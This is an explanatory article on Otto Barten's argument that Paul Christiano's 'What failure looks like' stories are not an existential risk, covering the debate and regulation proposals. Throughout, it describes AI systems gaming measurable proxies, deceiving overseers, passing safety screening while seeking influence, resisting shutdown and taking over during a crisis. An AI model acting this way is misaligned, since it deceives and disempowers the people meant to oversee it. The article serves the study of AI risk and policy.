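# Otto Barten's argument that "What Failure Looks Like" is not an existential risk

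## Christiano's two stories and what counts as existential

Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something equally final) by informing public debate. On 2 February 2024, Barten published *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk* on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI risk among other subjects. The post responds to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which tells two stories of humanity losing control of its future to AI. Barten argued that the stories have less than a 0.1% chance of ending in an existential event and that ordinary regulation is the way to deal with them.

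Christiano, a researcher who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center, thought that real failure would probably not match the stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He instead described a slow failure, "going out with a whimper", and a sudden one, "going out with a bang".

Christiano presents both stories as the most important problems to expect "if we fail to solve intent alignment". In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano defined intent alignment as an AI trying to do what its user wants it to do. By this definition, an intent-aligned AI can still make mistakes. In the 2019 post, Christiano doesn't estimate how likely the failure is, and assumes that AI improves slowly enough for people to deploy it widely first. If progress is much faster, Christiano expects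 events to look more like the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory.

### Part I: getting what can be measured

Goals differ in whether they give quick, measurable feedback. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages, see which ones work, and build a model that predicts Bob's reactions. But if they want to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, they have no quick measure of success, so trial and error is of little use and they have to understand what they are doing. Among his other examples, Christiano contrasts reported life satisfaction and wealth on paper, which are easy to measure, with living a good life and having effective control over resources, which are hard to measure.

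The clearest example is the gap between reported crime and actual crime. Reported crime is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. A police force can lower the number of reports by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report. As long as the force has few ideas and little time, lowering reported crime mostly means lowering actual crime too. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for ones that reduce reports, and many of those do nothing about burglary. In Christiano's account, law enforcement ends up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens into a false sense of security. Companies that pursue profit similarly move towards manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still own the shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money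 is having an effect.

For a while people cope by noticing when a proxy is being gamed, choosing a better one and banning the worst abuses. In the police example, they might replace the count of complaints with a survey of victims. Normal politics can handle the problems of this early period, which Christiano compares to corporate lobbying and to the trouble any institution has in getting its agents to serve its purposes.

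As the system grows more complex, people can no longer work out fixes by reasoning, so society relies on trial and error to find those too. But trial and error requires its own measure of a successful fix, and that measure will again be something easy to count, perhaps over a longer period. The original problem then recurs at a level people understand even less. Eventually, large attempts at reform run into what Christiano calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Part I's failure is permanent only if this stage occurs. If people can still see and repair bad proxies, the result is recurring scandals and reforms.

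Christiano gives several reasons why nobody would stop the process. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for some time, and educated people disagree about whether the situation is bad at all. People in popular reform movements sense that something is wrong but direct their efforts poorly. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. The appearance of prosperity is also one of the easily measured goals, so the system is optimising the very evidence that citizens would use to judge it.

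At the end of Part I, humanity survives but loses any real ability to influence where society is going. By the time civilisation spreads to the stars, present human values are one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

Part II adds a second danger to the same world: influence-seeking systems, whose behaviour tends to preserve and expand their own influence. A system need not have feelings to fit this definition. Christiano's examples of existing influence-seekers are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

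Ordinary training could produce such systems. Developers search through a vast number of policies, the procedures a system uses to choose its actions, and keep those that score well on some objective. Once the search reaches policies that model the world in detail, a policy that aims at influence will also score well, because scoring well gets a system deployed and trusted. Developers therefore cannot use the score to distinguish that policy from one that simply does the task.

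Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and gives a consideration on each side. Influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target, so influence-seeking may be the more common result. On the other hand, training changes policies gradually, so it might settle on systems that are roughly doing the right thing while influence-seeking is still too crude to earn a good score. Christiano is only partly reassured by this, because if the system still understands the intended goal imperfectly later in training, a small increase in influence-seeking would raise the score just as well as a small improvement in understanding. Christiano concludes that influence-seeking is very plausible by default, and that it is possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked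 hard to avoid it. Christiano bases these claims on arguments about what training would tend to select, and the post contains no experiments.

At first the influence-seekers behave well, because being useful is the best way to gain influence. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that people consult them more. Screening for good behaviour does not remove them, because any test for seeming harmless favours the systems that are best at seeming harmless. Christiano compares the safeguards to an immune system and says they work only while they are more sophisticated than the influence-seekers. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the safeguards must be automated too, and the same selection pressure then acts on them.

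Some systems fail early and visibly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People understand the danger in general terms but can't tell how large it is, and the remedies are expensive. If a society deals promptly with every small failure, it may never see a medium-sized one, which would have been the warning that justified drastic action.

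Society then becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Until that point, influence-seeking systems have a reason to behave well, because people can replace those that misbehave. Afterwards, nobody could replace them in a bad enough crisis, and what matters to such a system is how much it would control after the crisis. Christiano expects the correlated failure to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery first becomes impossible.

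The cascade starts when a few systems go wrong in response to the local shock and make it worse. That pushes other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained on, and they fail too. Frightened people and broken institutions add to the crisis. Christiano treats two mechanisms together here. Some systems turn against people because doing so is now to their advantage, and others just malfunction. He describes no plan or communication among them. They fail together because the same crisis reaches them all and changes every influence-seeker's incentives in the same direction. Afterward, the survivors share the world with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot remove.

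In a version without the destruction, military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens. They try to respond, but their response has to pass through the same automated institutions.

Christiano does not sharply separate the two parts. The world of Part I may rapidly turn into that of Part II, and a system pursuing a proxy that has broken down completely can look much like one that never pursued the proxy. Readers have often taken the systems in Part I for passive tools, but Christiano later clarified that they, like those in Part II, are agents.

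### What would make the stories existential

Barten takes his test for what counts as existential from the philosopher Toby Ord. *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Ord names three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". This reference calls any of the three an existential event. Barten makes the time scale explicit by requiring that a collapse or dystopia be stable over billions of years. An entry on the EA Forum explains that a planet-wide collapse that later generations repair is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

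Part I could meet the definition only as a dystopia, since its people are alive and its civilisation is expanding. Whether it does depends on what the stronger forces do with the future. A world where human values have only a weak influence might still contain a fair amount that humans would value, or almost nothing, and Christiano leaves this open in his last scene. Part II comes closer to meeting the definition because it has a catastrophe that Christiano calls unrecoverable, a lot of destruction, and permanent new rulers, though he does not write that humans die out there either. Barten found it unclear whether "going out" was supposed to mean an existential event.

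Two years after the post, Christiano told Filan that he had no bright line between a drastic loss and a moderate one, and preferred to think about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If alignment failed as badly as it could, he thought the loss would be close to total, though probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth. His default picture was still a gradual one, in which humans are like a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. So he does regard this kind of failure as existential in the broad sense of lost potential. Part of the disagreement with Barten arises because Christiano uses a sliding scale and Barten uses a threshold, which can lead to different conclusions about the same future.

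### One AI or many

Barten considers an older scenario the most likely route to an existential event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence*, described how a single AI might become far more capable than humanity and take over. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI good enough at AI research builds a better AI, which then does the research faster. The resulting system invents technologies that nobody can match and uses them as it deliberately and successfully seizes control. Bostrom's book contains many other scenarios, but most readers remember this one.

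In Christiano's stories, no single system needs such abilities. AIs hold power because people gave them jobs. Christiano told Filan that it was fair to compare them to a bad employee, if one imagines ten bad employees for every human. They would be hard to dismiss because nothing else could do the work as efficiently and because together they could prevent their dismissal. The two pictures differ less on deception. A reader's review beneath the 2019 post described Part II as the classic "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to, except that it happens piecemeal across society rather than in one machine.

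Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, which involves an overt takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political structures until they cross a critical threshold. Part I fits the accumulative description well. Part II describes a gradual build-up over years that ends abruptly.

To show that other researchers consider Christiano's stories existential, Barten quotes *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). Ngo and his co-authors sketch two ways in which misaligned AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work) could gain power. In one, AGIs design new weapons, which they say is the closest to Yudkowsky's early scenarios. In the other, people delegate more and more decisions to AGI assistants,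 until the AGIs effectively run large companies and other influential organisations. They cite Christiano's post for this second route, describing a "gradual erosion of human control" involving millions or billions of AGI copies. They add that misaligned AGIs in control of such levers of power would be an existential threat however they got there. This supports Barten's point about how people read the stories, but it is a judgement about the end state, and they give no probability of reaching it.

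*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers, out of 135 invited, to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be responsible. They were surveyed in August 2020. The survey described Part II as humans going extinct or permanently losing all influence over the future, and Part I as humans permanently losing some of it. The median answers for Christiano's two parts, for the single superintelligence, for war and for misuse all fell between 10% and 12.5%. Opinions varied widely, and the typical respondent reported a confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, so the figures are weak evidence about the world, but they do show how much Barten's view differed from the field's. A respondent who gave Christiano's two parts a combined 20% could accept Barten's bound of 0.1% only by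 putting the total chance of an existential catastrophe from AI below 0.5%.

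## Barten's case for low existential risk and ordinary regulation

People who worry about existential risk from AI often state one overall probability of doom. Barten wants them to state a separate probability for each threat model, meaning each account of the causal steps by which AI could lead to a given harm. A policy that prevents one kind of catastrophe may do nothing about another, so a wrong threat model leads to wrong decisions. Barten argues in the 2024 post that neither technical alignment (making an AI reliably do what its developers or users intend) nor a pause is the right remedy for the failures in Christiano's stories.

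### Things break and nobody takes over

Both stories involve many AIs, and Barten finds no deliberate takeover by one AI or a group in either. He describes things as "breaking" rather than "taking", and any existential event that followed would be an accident.

Christiano's wording gives this reading some support. In *What failure looks like* he calls the machines "potentially brittle", and he grants that the immediate effects of Part II might be hard to distinguish from the breakdown of any complex system. But he distinguishes Part II from an ordinary accident by the influence-seeking systems that remain afterwards. Barten's reading therefore fits the systems in Part II that malfunction better than the ones that turn against people because doing so is now to their advantage.

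Barten argues that a lot of technology would have to break down to cause an existential catastrophe. Extinction means that everyone dies, including isolated tribes in the Amazon and on remote islands who have barely any contact with the rest of the world and don't depend on it to survive. Barten thinks it impossible that technology breaking down elsewhere would kill them. Billions of other people also had little to do with AI when he wrote. He accepts that this may change, but expects fallback systems to keep farming and transport going. He would like more of these systems, especially low-tech ones that need little coordination, to make a heavily automated society more robust.

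An unrecoverable collapse is only slightly easier to reach, because Barten's definition requires it to last for billions of years. The fall of Rome doesn't count, since people recovered from it in roughly a thousand years. Even much worse collapses might be temporary. Barten recalls the futurist Anders Sandberg saying that hunter-gatherer societies are probably unstable, which would mean that survivors who returned to foraging would eventually move on from it.

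The remaining possibility is a permanent dystopia. Barten argues that keeping one in place would take a lot of coordination and many well-functioning systems, human or AI, and that a crowd of failing AIs can't provide either.

Isolated tribes and fallback systems are good evidence against extinction by malfunction. The argument about dystopia is weaker, because the systems in Part I don't fail in the sense Barten has in mind. The automated police force in Christiano's example keeps complaints low year after year, which is what its training rewarded. Part I raises the possibility that millions of such systems, each working well by its own narrow measure, could keep a bad society in place without anyone coordinating them. Barten assumes they couldn't and doesn't argue the point separately.

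### The four premises

Barten then describes four properties that the AIs in these stories would have.

Barten first argues that each AI in Christiano's stories must be far from takeover capability, the level at which it could seize control by itself. He infers this from the stories rather than from a forecast of AI progress. If many AIs could take over, the first slight misalignment, such as a conflict over resources, would lead to a successful takeover, and humanity wouldn't last long enough to go through the slow decline Christiano describes.

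A weak AI could still take over if people gave it a strong enough position. One that effectively ran the world's most powerful military alliance could do so easily. Barten concludes, again by reasoning backwards, that each AI in the stories runs only a small part of the world, "likely" less than 1%. With limits on both its ability and its position, no single AI can cause an existential event. But the limits apply to each AI separately, so a thousand AIs could each run 0.1% of the world and together run all of it.

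Barten's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that the AIs will have different goals and mostly won't want to coordinate. Different people and institutions will use them for different purposes. An American advertising company might have one and the Chinese military another. The AIs may cooperate when it helps them both, as people do, but they will often work against each other. Any that seek influence will seek it for themselves, and will have no reason to increase another's unless they also benefit. A group that did try to seize control would be acting against the interests of many other AIs and of all humans. Barten therefore expects separate failures, at different times and in different directions, rather than a correlated automation failure of the kind in Part II.

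Different goals are a good reason to doubt that the AIs would conspire, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would fail together, because the correlated failure Christiano describes comes from a shared crisis and requires no agreement. Suppose ten systems each fail in one year out of ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. But if a cyberattack knocks out all ten once a century, they fail together at least that often, even if their owners are rivals. Barten would also need to argue that AIs with different owners have different weaknesses, or that no single shock would reach most of them.

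The last property is gradual deployment. AIs in these stories get powerful positions because people deploy them there, and Barten expects deployments to be years apart and the whole process to take decades, which leaves time to correct failures. If an AI ruins one job or department, the developer can improve the next version. If it harms people, they can sue the company that used it, and the company will switch to a better version or stop using AI for that task. Governments will also make rules, as the EU had already done despite competitive pressure. Barten expects the same public response to any large harm, even an AI-run company using up too much oxygen, and so expects plenty of warnings before anything goes wrong on the scale of a civilisation.

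Feedback of this kind works best on failures that are visible and small enough to survive. This part of Barten's case has the most ordinary experience behind it, since societies have handled many technologies this way. Christiano agrees about the early period but thinks that people later lose the ability to tell which repairs work. Gradual deployment also doesn't make the final crisis gradual, because systems installed over thirty years can all be running on the day of the cyberattack.

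Barten concludes from these premises that the two stories combined have less than a 0.1% chance of leading to an existential event. This estimate is a judgment, since he gives no probabilities for the premises and no formula for combining them. It's unclear whether the 0.1% assumes that a world like Christiano's has already come about or includes the chance that it never does. After reading the comments, Barten became less willing to give any upper bound.

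In his backward reasoning, Barten excludes worlds where some AI is able to take over and counts their danger under takeover instead. A low risk estimate for Christiano's stories is therefore compatible with a high estimate of the risk from AI as a whole.

### Takeover by a team

Barten does think that humans could lose control in a world with many AIs, and he expects the risk to grow as the human share of all intelligence shrinks. He again draws a comparison with Rome, which relied more and more on frontier tribes of doubtful loyalty for its defence. This worked for a long time, until coalitions of these tribes invaded the empire under leaders who turned out to be disloyal. Something similar could happen to people who give AIs increasingly important tasks.

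He calls this a coordinated multipolar takeover and treats it as a separate threat model. It requires an AI-led team, possibly including humans, to become more powerful than the strongest human-led organisation. Barten's examples of what the team would have to surpass are NATO and the best computer defences people can put up. The team must then deliberately try to take control because it sees an advantage in doing so.

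There is a case for separating coordinated takeover from breakage, since the two would have different warning signs. But in Part II, many influence-seeking systems turn against people during the same crisis, each acting deliberately for its own benefit, without a team or a leader. This is neither plain breakage nor a coordinated takeover as Barten defines it. To keep his estimate for Christiano's stories low, Barten has to show that this scenario is very unlikely too, and his main support is the premise about differing goals.

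Barten ranks takeover by a single AI as the most likely route to an existential event, coordinated multipolar takeover second, and Christiano's stories last. He ranks single-AI takeover above coordinated takeover mainly because he expects AI to become capable enough to take over before people let advanced AIs run significant parts of the world. He says new technology often takes years or decades to reach practical use. Christiano's stories assume wide deployment comes first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves compared with how fast institutions adopt it. Barten supports his view with a general observation about technology rather than data on AI.

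### Regulating uses

In both scenarios with many AIs, an existential event would come late. By then, developers would have trained and sold the systems, and governments would probably have responded to public pressure with a first round of rules. Barten concludes that ordinary regulation fits these dangers. Societies usually let people build and sell a technology, see which uses cause trouble, and then restrict those uses. By that stage people know what the technology looks like, so they can estimate its risks better and draft and agree on rules more easily.

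Barten wants these rules to take effect at the point of application. They would govern where and how people may use an existing AI, without limiting its training. In his example, an AI doing the job of an employee with little power may need few rules, but the same AI acting as a chief executive or head of state would need heavy regulation, or perhaps a ban. As long as a model isn't capable of a takeover, he thinks its ability matters less than the harm it could do in a particular position.

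He suggests the tiers of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, as a model. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Most applications, including spam filters and computer games, face minimal rules or none. The Belgian regulator BIPT lists social scoring by public authorities among the prohibited uses, and the management of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses that must meet strict requirements. Barten also mentions talks between the US and China about keeping AI out of nuclear weapon systems. This would also restrict a use of AI rather than the technology itself.

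Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the Act also has a category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, defined by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Barten's proposal for Christiano's stories borrows the Act's tiers for uses and doesn't depend on this threshold.

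Barten thinks technical alignment is often unnecessary for these threat models if regulators control where AIs work. When an AI in a harmless position misbehaves, its owner can switch it off. Better alignment might make it a more valuable product, but in Barten's view that has nothing to do with existential safety. An AI in a position where it could kill people has to work well enough to avoid doing so. For example, a self-driving car needs a model of safe driving but not a detailed theory of ethics.

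The car example shows that making an AI safe in a narrow job can be a narrow problem, but it favours Barten's case because crashes are easy to count. In the jobs Part I discusses, such as policing, an AI could do the job badly and still pass every test a regulator knows how to set. Society also can't shut down its automated systems once it depends on them as heavily as it does in Part II. Barten's remedy has to take effect before then, so his claim about gradual deployment matters as much to his case for ordinary regulation as to his estimate of existential risk.

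Barten does not apply this argument to an AI capable of takeover. In that case, he thinks people would need either a pause or successful alignment combined with a way to stop other, unaligned AIs. He considers neither remedy necessary in Christiano's stories.

### Regulation before training

Less than six months earlier Barten, writing as Otto in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), had argued for much more drastic regulation. That post is mostly about takeover, and he warned that its argument might not hold for other existential risks from AI. Its premise is that one safe AI doesn't protect anyone if somebody else later builds a dangerous one, so humanity is safe only if nobody ever does.

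Yudkowsky's answer to this problem was a pivotal act, in which the first aligned superintelligence does something drastic to prevent any unaligned one. The toy example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Barten observed that the leading laboratories did not seem to be planning a pivotal act. Without one, governments would have to keep everyone else from getting dangerous AI even if one laboratory had solved alignment. If they could do that, they could also deny advanced AI to the leading laboratories, which amounts to a pause. A lasting pause would remove the risk even if nobody ever solved alignment.

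Barten considered one other way out, a favourable balance between offence and defence in which aligned AIs protect people from unaligned ones indefinitely, but he bet against it. He also thought the world was more likely to agree on good enough regulation of hardware or data than to solve alignment in time and then carry out a successful pivotal act. He therefore argued that the highest existential priority should be global regulation that could limit anyone's access to advanced AI for as long as necessary.

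Some readers of the 2023 post disagreed. One argued that an aligned AI able to do research and run industry could build such a large lead in resources that a later, misaligned AI would have no chance against it. On this view, a ban would be necessary only if alignment failed. Barten replied that an AI aligned to humans would have to respect their wishes, and that most people would find such a build-up frightening and want to limit it. Such limits would make the aligned AI's defence slower and less certain, but Barten's reply doesn't show that the defence would fail.

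Another reader worried that an authority strong enough to prevent unauthorised AI forever might have to be more stable than any state in history, and might lock in a society that most liberal democracies would reject. If that society were bad enough, the regulation itself would have created a permanent dystopia. Barten answered that his proposal would still let companies build AGI if they proved it was safe. He expected democracy and free expression to survive rules that stopped some industries and researchers from doing what they wanted. The reader wasn't persuaded, and asked what kind of institution could enforce such rules for centuries without being able to use the same surveillance against dissidents.

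Barten recommends regulation in both posts, but at different stages. He wants limits in place before anyone trains a model capable of takeover, since there may be no second chance. He is content to address the problems in Christiano's stories after the technology arrives, by correcting how it is used. These positions are consistent as long as people can tell which danger they face. The same model might pose both dangers, in which case the limits on training would have to come first, because Barten ranks takeover as the greater risk.

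His later proposals follow that order. In Time in November 2024, Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty, under which at least the US and China would halt potentially unsafe training once government AI safety institutes judged AI to be too close to escaping human control. Scholefield and colleagues develop the idea into a treaty that would regulate models above a threshold of training computation set by the institutes. The institutes, or other public bodies, would test these models during development, and states would have to pause any model whose risk the institutes found unacceptable. Unlike several rival proposals, the treaty would not let an international research laboratory go further than anyone else. It also leaves out systemic risks such as harm to the labour market, because the measures it draws on don't directly apply to them.

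## The objections in the comments and what Barten conceded

Barten's post drew a dozen comments, including his own replies. He had taken Christiano's stories to be about machines that break down, but several readers had in mind powerful AIs that work well and pursue their own goals. They thought his four premises (weak AIs, small roles, differing goals and staggered deployment) did little to make a world with such AIs safe.

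### Extinction as a side effect

One reader accepted all four premises for the sake of argument but said they had almost no bearing on how Part I could kill everyone. The reader argued that a stronger species usually drives a weaker one extinct by changing its environment while busy with something large nearby, and rarely by setting out to hunt it down. In this reader's version of Part I, people gradually lose real control while appearing to keep it, until they can't prevent their own extinction, which AIs cause while doing other things.

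Another commenter put the chance of extinction in Christiano's stories at about 90%, which is 900 times Barten's upper bound. They compared the AIs to humans, who have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without any master plan. They thought that powerful optimisers that change the world a lot and don't care about humans will generally drive humans extinct. Like Barten's number, the 90% is a judgment with no calculation behind it. Chimpanzees have also survived so far, partly because some people do care about them, so the chance of extinction depends a lot on whether the AIs would be completely indifferent to humans.

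The side-effect argument is a good answer to Barten's point about isolated tribes. A tribe in the Amazon would survive if electricity and supermarkets failed, but it needs air, water and land, and a thriving industrial economy can take those away.

Barten replied that humans have wiped out other life both deliberately, as with smallpox, and by accident. They also tend to fight animals that can put up some resistance, and he expected loggers to shoot orangutans that attacked their camp. He therefore thinks deliberate conflict is more likely when AI is close to humanity in power, and extinction as a side effect is more likely when AI is far ahead. Because he expects AI to improve gradually, he considers deliberate conflict more likely overall. But gradual improvement doesn't guarantee a fight. In Part I people hand over control willingly, so they may see no attack to resist.

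Barten agreed that an existential event could follow if people failed to notice that a team led by AI was close to being able to take over. If they notice early, they can ban the dangerous use. If they notice just in time, they win a major conflict, and if they notice slightly too late, they lose one. If they notice much too late, there may be no real conflict. Barten suggested that Christiano's stories might describe this last case. That is a considerable concession, because it leaves him arguing mainly that people will notice sooner.

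### The oxygen example

Barten gave the example of an AI-run company that uses too much oxygen, a harm he argued would provoke an outcry and lawsuits in time for governments to regulate. He attributed the example to Christiano, but *What failure looks like* doesn't mention oxygen. The example more likely comes from the "production web", a story the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021. In Critch's story, automated companies increasingly trade with each other and eventually use up resources that humans need and machines don't, including oxygen.

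The reader who raised the side-effect argument thought Barten's response would work only early in Part I. At that stage, journalists can report what the company is doing, courts can order it to stop, and legislators who ignore the problem can lose their seats. Later, in this reader's view, AIs run the media and the government as well as the company. The amount of oxygen that industry uses then depends on negotiations among AIs with different goals, and human objections matter only to the extent that some of those AIs care about them.

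The scale of the problem suggests that the later stage is the relevant one. At the present rate of burning fossil fuels, atmospheric oxygen would take thousands of years to fall to a dangerous level. For oxygen to run short within a human lifetime, industry would have to be many times larger than it is today, and AIs would probably be running most of it. Barten's response could still prevent the disaster if regulators acted decades ahead, before industry grew that large. But they would have to act on a forecast, whereas the trial and error he relies on responds to harm people can already see.

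Another commenter doubted that societies are good at stopping harmful uses of AI. They pointed to political polarisation from social media algorithms, automated spam and the declining quality of search results, and thought that even deepfakes would be hard to ban. Barten answered that people allow these things because they don't threaten humanity's existence. He inferred from the lack of a ban that society considers social media beneficial on balance. He also noted that Dutch secondary schools had recently banned smartphones during lessons to help children concentrate, and argued that if people can do that, they can also ban something to avoid extinction.

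The Dutch example shows that a society can restrict a popular technology when the harm is easy to see and a ban means giving up little. Banning AI from running companies or armies would mean giving up far more. The lack of a ban on social media also doesn't show that people approve of it, because a society that has lost some of its ability to act on its own judgment would fail to ban harmful things too.

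### Whether the AIs would work together

Barten had written that AIs with different goals would mostly not want to coordinate. One commenter thought the opposite, because humans mostly want to coordinate to gain from trade, and developers would probably train AIs to be cooperative too. The commenter added that more intelligent AIs should also find trades that people miss, and that even the American advertising AI and Chinese military AI in Barten's example might have something to offer each other.

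Barten agreed that AIs might coordinate better than people, but he expected their interests to be as varied as human interests. He argued that if some AIs tried to disempower humanity, many other AIs and all human-led groups would probably resist, since the existing order would suit them better than the new one. He later gave the example of a chief executive AI that let its factory use so much oxygen that people suffered. A journalist AI would have a great story, and a policymaker AI would then write a rule against it. He called the assumption that all the AIs' actions push towards extinction a significant mistake.

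This is Barten's best reply in the thread, because rival institutions do expose each other's misconduct. But he assumes the journalist AI is trying to inform people. In Part I, developers would have trained it on something they could measure, such as readership or how much readers trust it. It would expose the factory if that improved its score, but a reassuring story might score equally well. Rivals can also cooperate in ways that harm everyone else, as companies in a cartel do.

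Commenters on *What failure looks like* had a similar argument in 2019. Richard Ngo, whose later paper Barten cites, argued that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other and try to prevent one. He compared Part II to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment. Society might never recover from that, he said, but it is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. Wei Dai answered that strong coordination isn't necessary. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power at around the same time because each saw an advantage in it. Ngo thought such a failure would be difficult if each AI had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He later became less confident in Part II, partly because the post doesn't explain how well the AIs would have to cooperate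 to stop humans from dealing with them one at a time.

The warlord example fits Christiano's mechanism, in which a shared crisis changes every system's incentives at once. This limits how much safety Barten's system of checks can add. In the earlier invented example, each AI fails independently in 10% of years. Increasing the number of AIs from two to ten cuts the chance that they all fail in the same year from 1% to one in ten billion. But if a shared shock also disables all of them in 1% of years, the chance falls only from about 2% to 1%, and adding more AIs can't bring it below 1%.

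In that case, it helps to have AIs that the shock doesn't affect. If each of the ten had an independent 50% chance of withstanding it, the shock would disable all ten only about once in 100,000 years. So Barten could be right if AIs from different developers have sufficiently different weaknesses. He wrote that the balance of power would probably prevent extinction even under conditions unlike those the AIs were trained on, because some AIs would have the job of preventing disasters, as some people do now. He didn't explain why those AIs would keep working when the others failed.

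AIs might also cooperate on a large scale without permission. If many agents from a single developer did so, it would suggest that large groups of AIs can organise themselves, though Barten had already accepted that AIs might be good at coordinating. It would be weak evidence against his claim about interests, since AIs working for rival companies or governments may have much less reason to help each other.

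### Intentional takeover and the value of alignment

One commenter rejected Barten's description of the stories as accidents. They thought Part II was clearly an intentional takeover by AIs, and that Part I was closer to one than Barten suggested. They also thought technical work could help, because some of the AIs would understand what was going on, and people could probably avoid the problem if they could find out what those AIs knew. For example, the automated police force in Part I might know that it was suppressing reports of burglary while every official statistic looked good.

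Christiano's comments mostly support this reading. In 2019, Carl Shulman complained that the wording of *What failure looks like* misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize control, and he cited a Vox article that had made this mistake. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II and that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He also accepted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. So Barten was not the first to read the stories as describing a breakdown, and the post's wording was partly responsible.

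Christiano told Shulman that Part I was also misleading. It describes the last period when people could still have prevented disaster, which might seem short to an onlooker. He expected a robot takeover to follow soon after, perhaps within about a year, because he thought technological progress would become extremely fast. Barten's argument from gradual deployment assumes decades of feedback, but if Christiano is right about the pace, regulators might get only a year or two at the stage that matters most.

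In a later exchange, Ngo asked whether the AIs in Part I, like those in Part II, understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. Christiano said they do. The trial and error in Part I is done by people, who don't understand what the AIs are doing and so choose them by trying them out and keeping the ones that seem to work. According to a comment under the 2019 post, Christiano also said that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in", meaning that bad proxies become a permanent problem mainly because AIs act to keep the power they have.

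Barten still did not see how technical alignment would reduce the risk. If an AI can't reliably do what anyone wants, he argued, nobody will put it in a powerful position, and Christiano's stories can't begin. Better alignment would make AI more reliable, so people would give it more powerful positions and the risk from these stories would increase. He conceded that alignment might still reduce the risk of takeover by a single AI. He could also see how it would help to work on an AI that reliably did what humanity as a whole wants, based on some method of combining people's preferences, and that adjusted itself as goals and circumstances changed.

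This argument is partly plausible, since techniques that make an AI more dependable in everyday use also make it easier to sell for important jobs. But companies and governments decide whether to deploy an AI by looking at its behaviour, and in Part II the influence-seeking systems behave well until they no longer have a reason to. An AI can therefore seem reliable enough to run a company without being aligned with anyone. Research that revealed its real aims could stop people from deploying it, which would reduce the risk that Barten expects alignment to increase.

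Christiano also offered both stories as accounts of what happens if intent alignment fails. If it succeeded, neither would happen as he tells it. People could still use obedient AIs to harm each other, and combining everyone's preferences might help with that, but the 2019 post is about a different problem.

### A bad society that lasts

Barten's argument deals mostly with extinction. One commenter thought he had missed the possibility that humanity might survive in a badly run society it could no longer change. The AIs might even keep people alive in terrible conditions, because the number of living humans is easy to measure.

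Barten replied that if anything suboptimal counted as existential, the term would cover everything that is or ever could be wrong with the world. He said his post was about existential risk as Ord and others define it. The commenter then narrowed the claim to suffering on an astronomical scale, such as a dystopia that covered a galaxy, lasted for thousands of years or contained an enormous number of beings capable of suffering.

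Barten was right that an inefficient society isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe, and a dystopia that lasted only thousands of years wouldn't meet his requirement of billions. But Ord's definition includes permanent dystopia, so it doesn't exclude the commenter's main example. If people have permanently lost the power to change their society, the remaining question is whether that society is bad enough to have destroyed most of humanity's potential. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which uses Ord's definition, first considers whether AI will disempower humanity completely and then, as a separate step, whether that would be an existential catastrophe.

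*Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that people can greatly influence the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk. It says an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were all either extremely good or nearly worthless. The commenter's society could fall in between, and preventing it could still be very important even if Barten's definition excluded it.

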